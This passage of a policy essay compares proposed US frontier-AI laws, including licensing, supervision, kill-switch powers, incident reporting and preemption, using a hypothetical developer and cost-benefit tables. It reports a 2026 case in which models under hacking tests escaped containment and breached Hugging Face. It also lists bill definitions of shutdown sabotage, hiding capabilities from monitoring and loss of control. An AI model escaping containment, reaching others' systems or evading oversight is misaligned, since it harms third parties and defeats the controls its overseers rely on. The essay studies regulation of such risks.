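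The law would ban developers that do not submit to supervision from certain activities, such as training above a compute threshold. At first, supervisors would mostly collect reports and spread good practice between companies. If they found serious risks, they could require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. Wills argues that this suits a field where many of the worst risks are still speculative, because the government can learn about them without setting rules too early. Supervisors would also learn of new capabilities before the public did.

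Wills acknowledges several dangers. Supervisors may defer to companies that know more and pay far better. Their remit may grow until they neglect the most serious risks. They may use their discretion arbitrarily or hold back useful products, and companies may not know how to comply. The secrets supervisors collect would make them a target for hackers. He thinks careful design and good hiring can manage these problems.

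Regulatory capture seems the most serious problem with supervising AI developers. With only five to ten companies to supervise, an official would work closely with one or two, and one of those would be the obvious next employer. Supervision also needs at least a rough standard for when to delay a launch. Without one, a developer faces the same uncertainty as under the 2024 permit bill, where a panel could score its reputation. Supervision is still easier to begin than a permit system, because officials can start by gathering information and don't have to decide on every model.

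### Evidence from licensed occupations

A fit-and-proper test is a limited form of occupational licensing, which economists have studied extensively. The share of American workers who needed a state license for their job rose from less than 5 percent in the early 1950s to about a quarter by 2008. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without a license. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared workers near state borders and found that licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by 17 to 27 percent.

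Stricter licensing often doesn't improve the work, which makes the higher pay harder to defend. In a 2015 review, the Obama White House found that stricter licensing came with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies, and with higher prices in 9 of 11. Kleiner and Evan Soltas later estimated that licensing reduces the total value that workers and customers get from an occupation by an average of 12 percent. Midwifery is an exception. Research on American midwife licensing laws from 1900 to 1940 found that the laws reduced deaths among mothers by around 7 percent.

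These figures are a strong warning against licensing every AI engineer. They are less relevant to approving perhaps ten senior people at each of ten companies, since a hundred approvals would hardly change the supply of engineers. The evidence on midwives suggests that a license is worthwhile when mistakes can kill, customers can't judge the work themselves, and an examiner can recognize competence. Frontier AI may meet the first two conditions but so far doesn't clearly meet the third.

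### Four difficult developers

Suppose Larkfield extends its training run to 116 days and crosses 10^26 FLOP, but had only $40 million in revenue last year and relies on investors to pay for nearly everything. It is a frontier developer but not a large one. In Illinois it must publish a basic transparency report, report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. It does not need a safety framework or an audit, and the act's main fines apply only to large developers. Davis Polk likewise describes New York's enforcement powers as directed at large developers.

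The delay in the revenue criterion widens this gap. If Larkfield's chatbot became a success in February 2027 and earned $3 billion by December, the company would stay in the lighter class until January 2028, because the criterion is based on the previous calendar year's revenue. A spending criterion would apply sooner, since a laboratory spends heavily before it earns anything. But a $1 billion spending threshold would still exclude a laboratory that trained one frontier model for $300 million. By Shavell's reasoning, such a company needs prior rules more than a rich one does, because it could not pay for a disaster. British financial regulation avoids the problem by requiring authorization for the activity, whatever the firm earns.

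A company might also try to put its model in a small subsidiary. This would fail in Illinois, where the law adds up the revenue of all companies under common control. A subsidiary with no sales would still be a large frontier developer if its parent had $5 billion in revenue. But if a technology giant pays for most of a laboratory's work without controlling it, the giant's revenue doesn't count. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text has no such rule, so three sister companies spending $400 million each would each fall below the $1 billion threshold. They expect courts to borrow tests of common control from banking and labor law, and think evasion would be obvious among so few firms.

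Rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. Illinois could plausibly enforce its rules against a laboratory in Shenzhen that sells access to customers in Chicago, because the laboratory would have business there to lose. If the laboratory only publishes weights that people in Chicago download, the state may have a legal claim but no assets from which to collect a fine. A license requirement would have the same weakness unless it also affected the developer's dealings with customers. Britain does this in finance, where a firm that lacks the required authorization generally can't enforce its contracts against customers. A similar rule for AI would deter a foreign company that sells subscriptions, but not one that gives its model away.

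The last case is a supermarket group with $60 billion in revenue that trains a program to predict demand for milk. Its revenue is high enough for a large developer, but the compute criterion and the requirement that a model be general-purpose exclude it from all three laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition of AI research would exclude it too. If the group trained its own shopping assistant with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on general text, however, it would have the full duties, including a yearly audit in Illinois, even if the assistant were years behind the frontier. Weil and colleagues suggest an exemption process that could release such a model from some duties if months of use had shown that it did not materially contribute to a given risk. The group could afford the audit in the meantime, but the state would learn little from it.

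## Incidents in testing and the federal bills of 2026

In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that models they were testing had reached other organizations' computer systems. The case that most influenced Congress involved OpenAI. On 21 July the company announced that two of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while it was testing their hacking skills. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. Hugging Face had reported the breach a week earlier.

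The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models or datasets, according to Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models*. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI's models had escaped an environment meant to contain them, and one of those models was not commercially available.

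### Which tier would have applied?

A rule on release would have done little to prevent the breach, because OpenAI was running both models itself and no launch or customer was involved. A government review before GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale might have found that the model was good at hacking, but OpenAI would then have had even more reason to test those skills internally.

A development license could have applied if its conditions continued after training. For example, a regulator could let Larkfield, the invented developer, train its model on condition that it later test the model only in an environment inspectors have approved. If the license covered only the training plan, Larkfield would have no remaining duties under it by the time of the test.

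The developer tier fits the facts best, because the failure was in how a company ran its tests. Rules at this tier can cover the test environment, the staff who monitor it, and how soon the company must warn the owner of any system its model reaches. California's frontier law was already in force in July and also applies to this stage, but it mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

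Liability also suits a breach of this size. Hugging Face knows whose models caused it, and OpenAI can afford to pay. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would make the developers and operators of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) liable for hacking: Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. Lawsuits would be a weaker protection if the next model to escape a test shut down a hospital network.

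### The AI Kill Switch Act on the facts of July

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users and shut it down. Companies would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days of learning about them. After such an incident, the department could order a company to act, once it had consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

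The bill tells the department to consider orders that stop short of a full shutdown, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version, and to take account of the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey the order in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails, and the company can go to a federal appeals court. Defying an emergency order can cost a company $20 million a day.

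The bill applies to a company that operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices, offers that system to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the July breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

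The text allows a broader reading. The definition of a covered company includes conditions on offers and revenue, but the definition of a covered technology mentions only the cost of computing. A company that qualifies because of one product might therefore also need a way to shut down an expensive model it has never sold.

The revenue condition leaves another gap, because it has the same delay as the state laws and counts each system's revenue separately. Even if Larkfield were already a large company, a model it launched in March 2027 would stay outside the act until January 2028, unless the department treated all of Larkfield's models as a single technology.

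The larger problem is that the bill excludes tests. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown, a model hiding its capabilities or actions from monitoring, unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and loss of control, which the bill defines as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. These count only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Fox News says the OpenAI breach would "probably not" trigger the bill.

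A lawyer for the government could argue otherwise, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models were no longer in one when they reached Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was part of a structured test. OpenAI could also dispute that the models pursued an unintended goal, because the evaluation prompted them "to pursue advanced exploitation", as Roll Call reported. The government would have to answer that OpenAI intended the hacking but not the target.

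Some exclusion makes sense because testers provoke bad behavior on purpose, and developers would have a reason to test less if everything testers provoked counted as an incident. A narrower exclusion could cover only behavior that stays inside the test environment. It would cover a model that tries to resist shutdown on Larkfield's isolated machines, but a model that reaches someone else's computer would still count as an incident.

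Congress would have to make that change, because the bill gives the department no power to update the definition of an incident. The department could close the revenue gap by rule, however, since the bill directs it to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology every year.

Even on the broadest reading, the department could act only after determining that an incident "has occurred". That is a sensible limit on the power to shut down a product, but it means a kill switch mostly limits how long an incident lasts. A kill switch also does little about open-weight models, because no developer can switch off the copies. A developer that only publishes files may not even be offering a hosted service or anything similar.

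Lieu and Moran had support from groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, quotes Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, who compares the shutdown requirement to brakes, which he calls "the reason cars go fast". The comparison works better for the duty to maintain the switch, which is a small burden for a careful company, than for the government's power to use it, because the government can suspend a company's product before any appeal, a risk that brakes don't pose to a driver.

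### Six proposals side by side

The Kill Switch Act was one of several federal proposals in the second half of 2026. The proposals differ in which companies and models they would cover, who could stop a model, and how much state law would remain in force.

| Proposal | Main tier | Trigger | Who could stop a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Deployment | $100 million of computing, an offer to others, $500 million in revenue | Homeland Security, after an incident | No preemption |
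| FRONTIER Act | Developer | 10^26 operations, with spending and revenue for heavier duties | Commerce, if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Replaces certain state rules, or only weaker ones in the November version |
| Senate draft | Developer and deployment | The most advanced capabilities | The government, by blocking a release | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Developer | Very large models, with high AI revenue or research spending | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides some state laws |
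| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development | Capability | The law itself, through a ban and a pause | None mentioned in the sponsors' summary |
| White House accord | Developer | A company's signature | Nobody | None |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft they had released in June. The sponsors also referred to the July breach. In a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin cited an advanced system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment.

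Two of the proposals were still private drafts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shared its bill with members of Congress. Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating the other, and Reuters obtained its terms from aides and others. No text of the Senate bill had appeared by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

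### Reporting a breach and stopping a model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would probably have required OpenAI to report the July breach. The bill's critical safety incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights and "loss of control" of a model, whether or not anyone is harmed. The bill excludes some tests, but only for incidents in which a model deceives its own developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary whose writer disclaims any legal training, reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. That reading seems right, although the bill's definitions don't explain the phrase.

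This would bring much earlier warnings than the Illinois law, under which the theft of weights counts only if someone dies or is injured. A federal office could learn from ten harmless escapes before a harmful one occurred.

The power to stop a model is narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk would count as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

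The damage from the July breach would not have met that standard on its own. But the bill covers future risk, so the Secretary could argue that a model able to leave its test environment and attack one company might soon attack a power grid. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, applies only after an incident has happened, but it has a lower threshold for harm and no threshold for loss of control.

Suppose Larkfield has extended its training run past 10^26 operations, still has only $40 million in yearly revenue, and finds that its unreleased model has entered a power company's network. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could order Larkfield to stop using the model, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. This emergency power covers frontier developers of any size. The Kill Switch Act would not apply because Larkfield earns too little. The Senate draft would let the government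 block a release, but Larkfield hasn't planned one. The draft would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Whether this duty covers an unreleased model would depend on the final wording.

Anthropic's draft would cover Larkfield only if the company spent heavily on research. According to Baker Botts, the June framework behind the draft applies to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and exceed the same limits of 50 people or $1 billion. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

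Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from a hasty or political order, and courts can act within hours in an emergency. But officials would have to gather convincing evidence over that weekend, mostly from Larkfield itself. The FRONTIER Act lets officials act first and defend the order afterwards, which suits a fast-moving incident better. The expiry dates on its orders limit the damage from a mistake, though 45 days offline could still ruin a company with a single product.

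The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a clause after the Commerce Department's export letter of June. The clauses would make it harder for an administration to use powers such as export controls as an informal license, though it might still cite a different reason for the same restriction.

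### Who needs a license under the FRONTIER Act?

The FRONTIER Act contains a license, but the developer doesn't need it. Commerce would license independent verification organizations, which then assess the largest developers.

Developers fall into three classes with increasing duties. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report for each new model and report incidents. A large developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months, must also write and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an auditor each year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also give a licensed verifier continuing access to its records.

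Updating the figures monthly removes the delay in the state laws' revenue criterion. But a developer must meet both the revenue and spending criteria, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on models for its own use and sold nothing would have only the basic duties. Anthropic's framework avoids this because either high revenue or high spending is enough to qualify. The difference matters because the July breach involved an unreleased model.

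The bill also lets Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. Officials must take improvements in training methods into account when they set a threshold, but these improvements can be a reason to lower it, which only Congress could do.

The verifier has to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If B is the expected benefit, and p and H are the probability and harm of each possible catastrophe, a model passes when

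B > Σ p × H,

where Σ means adding up over all the catastrophes. Suppose Larkfield's model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, and the model passes. At a 5 percent chance the expected harm is $25 billion, and it fails.

This standard at least describes what counts as acceptable, which most AI laws don't. But it permits more danger from a more useful model, and because it only compares totals, it doesn't require Larkfield to add a cheap safeguard that would halve the 1 percent. The definition also leaves open how to weigh deaths against money. Above all, nobody can yet estimate p for a frontier model with any confidence, so two honest verifiers could disagree by a factor of a hundred.

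Verifiers do have a reason to be strict. Commerce must revoke a verifier's license if the models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But developers choose and hire their own verifiers, and very few companies would be large enough to need one, so losing a single client might put a verifier out of business. The bill requires verifiers to demonstrate their independence from the industry, and it requires the Government Accountability Office to report on that independence every year.

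The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports this division of labor, arguing that it uses the expertise of private specialists and avoids writing technical standards into law. Commerce would set the licensing criteria and step in only when danger is imminent. This is a reasonable way to start when the government has few experts of its own. But it leaves the hardest judgment to private organizations, which would have to develop their methods within months because the bill gives Commerce only 180 days to write the licensing rules.

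The Senate negotiators disagree about who should test models. Klobuchar wants any agreement to make developers work with government experts, who would verify and test their models.

### A ban and a pause

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Their bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also halt development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It is the strictest of the proposals because it applies at the development tier and outlaws an activity without waiting for an incident.

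Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. He bases his argument on developers' statements that they may not be able to control what they build. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the companies' plans to Russian roulette, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good legislation.

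A model's capability triggers the bill's rules. The summary defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria also include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorization, and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

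These definitions may already cover existing models. OpenAI's models entered a secured system without authorization in July, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in September that its newest model, Astra, might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If one criterion were enough, the ban could cover existing models as soon as it took effect, and the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of products already in use. If all the criteria were required, the ban might not cover any model until it was too late to enforce. The ambiguity matters because individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison.

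The pause raises a similar problem. The summary doesn't define "advanced AI" or give a compute threshold, so Larkfield couldn't tell from it whether to stop training. The length of the pause would also depend on the administration, since one that disliked regulation could end it quickly by writing minimal rules, and one that disliked AI could prolong it by leaving the agency unfinished.

The July breach partly supports this bill because it is evidence for one of Sanders' premises, that a leading developer can fail to contain a model. But a pause on training alone would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI had already trained both models. The agency's duty to monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including unauthorized cyberattacks, is more relevant, and Congress could create that duty without a pause.

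President Trump takes nearly the opposite position. AP reports that he resists anything that could hinder an industry he considers critical for global competition and the stock market, and that he encourages "self-policing". In September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety auditors, but does not rule out later regulation.

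The accord puts its commitments at the developer tier, where they could cover a test like the one in July. Unlike the bills, it was in place by the autumn. Its weakness is that a company can sign it and then do less than it promised without breaking any law.

### A floor or a ceiling for state law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has been the most contested part of these proposals. A federal ceiling sets the most that any state may require, and a floor sets the least. A federal law that gave developers 15 days to report an incident would replace New York's 72-hour deadline if it set a ceiling, but would leave that stricter deadline in place if it set a floor.

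The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

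The June discussion draft would have preempted state laws on model development for three years but left states free to regulate deployment and use, dividing federal and state power along the same line as the tiers. A state could still have regulated an employer's use of the Lyon firm's CV ranker, but not how a developer trained the underlying model. Saxena (2026) notes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft would also have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

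The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois acts as examples of laws the clause targets, although the word "new" could be read to spare laws already in force.

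Supporters of preemption argue that companies need one set of rules. Houchin, quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. It also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

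About $561 billion of the estimate is extra tax revenue that CCIA attributes to faster adoption of AI, so nearly all of the estimate depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The number of state laws is also a weak argument for the FRONTIER Act's clause, which targets a few closely related statutes. Uniform rules would help more with the many state laws on hiring, privacy and other uses of AI, but the Act would leave most of those in place.

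Opponents included unions and consumer groups. Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, rejected any limit on states' efforts to protect workers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said state legislators had been a "backstop" during two decades in which Congress failed to act on technology. His argument is strong against preempting state law without setting federal requirements, but weaker against a federal law that requires more than the states do. The FRONTIER Act's independent verification of the largest developers goes further than California's or New York's law.

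Lieu has said that federal rules could preempt state ones once Congress sets a "reasonable standard", but he would reject a bill that treats the federal standard as a ceiling. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI had said the June draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue.

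On 19 November, Trahan released a new outline under which the clause would set a minimum standard and override only weaker state laws. Politico reported that her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The full text had not appeared by the end of November.

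With a floor, industry would lose much of what it wanted from the bill. Larkfield would have to comply with the federal rules and every stricter state rule, as it would today, though states could no longer set weaker or conflicting rules in the same areas. A floor is better for safety as long as methods are changing quickly, because a state can try a stricter audit or a shorter deadline and Congress can copy it if it works.

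### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won majorities in the November elections of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, effective January 2027. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Lieu won the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, won a seat in the House.

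Democrats still can't pass a law alone. They are four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

Preemption is the most valuable concession Democrats could offer in return, and Trahan's revision grants most of it before negotiations begin. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their bills with the White House's March framework. According to AP, that framework calls for protecting children, limiting electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI. None of these goals would have required OpenAI to report the breach at Hugging Face.

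In early December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law and no agreement on preemption. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package. Lieu wanted to pass the Kill Switch Act before the old Congress ended on 3 January. Bills that fail to pass by then lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them, which would give Lieu and Moran a chance to rewrite the exclusion for structured testing.

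Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier because the public was paying attention and state laws were adding pressure. That pressure will probably grow, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and their legislatures can pass frontier AI laws while Congress negotiates.

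## Is each tier proportionate?

Each of these proposals would impose a burden that a legislature has to justify. Under the EU's proportionality test, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. The test doesn't bind Congress, but any legislature can use it as a checklist.

### How much testing can a regulator demand?

Mougán and colleagues show how the principle works in practice on a narrower question than licensing. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and the European AI Office held workshops on how demanding those evaluations may be. The paper that came out of the workshops appeared in *Science* in February 2026 and as a preprint in March. Its two lead authors work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

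In their account, an evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. They suggest four criteria. A test of hacking skills, for example, should be realistic, so that the model has to work with incomplete information as an attacker would. It should be sensitive enough to detect progress, which it can't do if every model passes or every model fails. It should be specific to a real line of attack. It should also be rigorous, meaning that it reliably measures what it is meant to measure.

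An evaluation is necessary if no other is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to secret parts of a model or an interruption of service. At the balancing step, the regulator weighs the information an evaluation provides against its burden, taking account of the model's risk and the provider's size. If the burden is clearly excessive, a less informative but less burdensome evaluation may be the right one.

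The paper discusses three existing hacking tests. HonestCyberEval points the model to the sections of code that contain planted flaws. It is cheap, and a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to be dangerous, but passing doesn't show much about whether a model is dangerous. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. All three can be necessary, because each provides some level of information at a lower cost than the others could. A regulator could therefore start Larkfield on HonestCyberEval and require the harder tests only if the model did well. Mougán and colleagues think this also respects the precautionary principle, another binding principle of EU law, because testing continues until the evaluators are confident in their estimate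 of the risk.

They leave three problems to researchers: how much information is needed at a minimum, when two evaluations count as equally effective, and how to make testing cheaper or less intrusive without learning less. They expect the final choice to require a value judgment even with better methods. They don't address whether a regulator should be able to refuse permission. The same three steps can be applied to a whole tier, but with much less evidence.

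### A license to train

If Larkfield needed a license before any training run above 10^26 FLOP, the aim would be to prevent serious harm from an unreleased model, for example through theft of the weights or an escape during testing. This aim is legitimate, and the breach at Hugging Face showed that a model can do damage before its release.

Whether the license would achieve this depends on its conditions. Inspectors can check Larkfield's security before training begins, but a condition about the model's capabilities would rely on Larkfield's guesses. No legislature has adopted such a license, so there is no record of one preventing harm. The license would also be inconsistent if its compute threshold missed a small model trained on virus genomes, just as a ban on gas heaters would be if it exempted old ones.

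The obvious milder measure is notification. Suppose Larkfield had to file its security plan 60 days before training, and officials could stop the run if they found a serious fault. They would have the same file and the same time to read it as under a license, but Larkfield could go ahead if they did nothing. Guha and colleagues point out that milder measures have problems too, since disclosure rules may demand information that nobody can collect, and registration criteria may not track risk. But a license that relied on the same information and criteria would share these problems.

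The default matters most for security. If an overworked office misses a fault and someone steals the weights, no later order can recover them. It is therefore reasonable to argue that an inspector should have to approve the company's security before a large run. The argument doesn't extend to approving the model's expected capabilities, because officials have no standard for refusing. Until they have one, requiring that approval as part of the license would add delay without much protection and would probably fail at the necessity step.

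The delay can be expensive. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler use, Larkfield's run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million over 116 days, or about $600,000 a day. If the chips stood idle for a 60-day review, Larkfield would lose about $36 million, roughly half the price of the run. It could avoid most of this loss by applying before it rents the chips, but a refusal would still leave it without the model.

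### A qualification for developers

A qualification requirement is meant to keep firms out of frontier development if they can't protect a model, test it competently or pay for the harm it might cause.

For security, the milder alternative is a yearly audit against the same standard. An auditor would look for the same faults as a licensing official, but a new company might operate for a year before its first audit. Requiring the first audit before the company trains a large model would solve this. That would be a light qualification requirement, since the company would have to meet only one condition and could choose how to meet it.

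Staff competence is harder to justify as a condition. Until regulators have a proven way to judge it, a competence test might exclude good candidates and admit bad ones, so its suitability is doubtful.

Shavell's work suggests that requiring developers to hold a minimum amount of assets would make the threat of a lawsuit more effective. But the amount is difficult to set. A $2 billion minimum would barely admit Larkfield and would keep out most startups, yet it would leave four-fifths of a $10 billion harm uncovered. A minimum high enough to cover a $1 trillion harm would exclude nearly every developer and amount to a ban. Requiring insurance is less restrictive because a company can buy cover without owning the full sum, but it works as well as an asset minimum only if insurers can observe how careful the company is.

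Qualification requirements affect few companies, but they are much harder on small ones. If adequate security cost $10 million a year, it would take a quarter of Larkfield's $40 million revenue, but only 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that makes $20 billion. Mougán and colleagues want regulators to weigh burden against a provider's capacity, which supports giving small developers a restricted authorization like the one new British banks can get. A company that trains only small models under a compute cap usually has less for thieves to steal, so it could meet the full standard later. Requiring the full standard from the first day would therefore often fail the necessity step.

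### A conduct rule for deployment

The EU's duties for the Lyon firm's CV ranker are a good example of a conduct rule. One aim is to prevent unfair discrimination in hiring, and the duties suit it well because the firm can test the finished program on realistic CVs and correct any problems it finds. The duties haven't taken effect yet, so there is no evidence that they reduce unfair rejections, and self-certification makes the results less reliable.

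One alternative is to rely on laws that apply to everyone. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends that Congress preempt state and local laws on the design, training and validation of AI models, while states keep enforcing general laws, such as consumer protection laws. A general ban on discrimination restricts the Lyon firm less than a duty to test, but it probably wouldn't work as well. Rejected applicants can't see how the program ranked everyone else, so few would know they had a case.

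General law works better where the victim notices the harm. If a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund and the shop refuses to pay, the customer knows what happened and whom to complain to. A special testing duty for such chatbots would be hard to defend as necessary. But liability may also discourage innovation. Gans (2024), an economic study of how fast society should adopt AI, cites research in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability.

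The burden of a conduct rule depends on how widely the product is used. Suppose testing the CV ranker costs €60,000 a year. If the program screens 300,000 applicants, that is 20 cents each. For a specialist program that screens 300, it is €200 each, and a simpler test might be more proportionate. With that adjustment, the testing duty would probably pass all three steps. But it would fail the first step as a way to prevent theft or an escape before release, because it applies only once someone offers or uses the program.

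### Illustration: a rule costing $200 million a year

The balance step is hardest for rules against rare disasters. Suppose a rule costs developers and the government $200 million a year in total. It breaks even if

Δp × H = $200 million,

where H is the size of the harm and Δp is how much the rule reduces the yearly chance of it.

| Harm prevented | Reduction in yearly chance needed to break even |
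|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 2 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.2 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.02 percentage points |

A $1 billion harm alone would justify the rule only if such harms were common and the rule prevented many of them. For a $1 trillion harm, reducing the probability by 1 in 5,000 would be enough. Imagining a larger disaster therefore makes it easier to justify a rule with a probability that nobody can check.

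Suppose the rule halves the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. One expert puts the yearly chance without the rule at 1 in 1,000, which makes the benefit $500 million a year. Another puts it at 1 in 100,000, which makes the benefit $5 million. The rule's cost of $200 million a year is less than half the first figure but 40 times the second. Experience won't settle the disagreement soon. The first expert would give a 99 percent chance of ten years without a disaster and the second 99.99 percent, so ten such years would be little evidence for either estimate.

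*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) draws on work in risk science which holds that risk exists in the world but that measurements of it are "inter-subjective at best". So even a careful estimate depends partly on which experts the regulator consults. If the regulator published the probability behind a rule, critics could at least dispute it directly.

The calculation also changes if the rule covers the wrong models. The next table uses the first expert's estimate. In the second row, 70 percent of the risk comes from models the rule doesn't cover. In the third, the rule covers twice as many models, which doubles the cost, but the extra models are all harmless.

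| Coverage | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every dangerous model and no harmless ones | $500 million | $200 million |
| Most of the risk missed | $150 million | $200 million |
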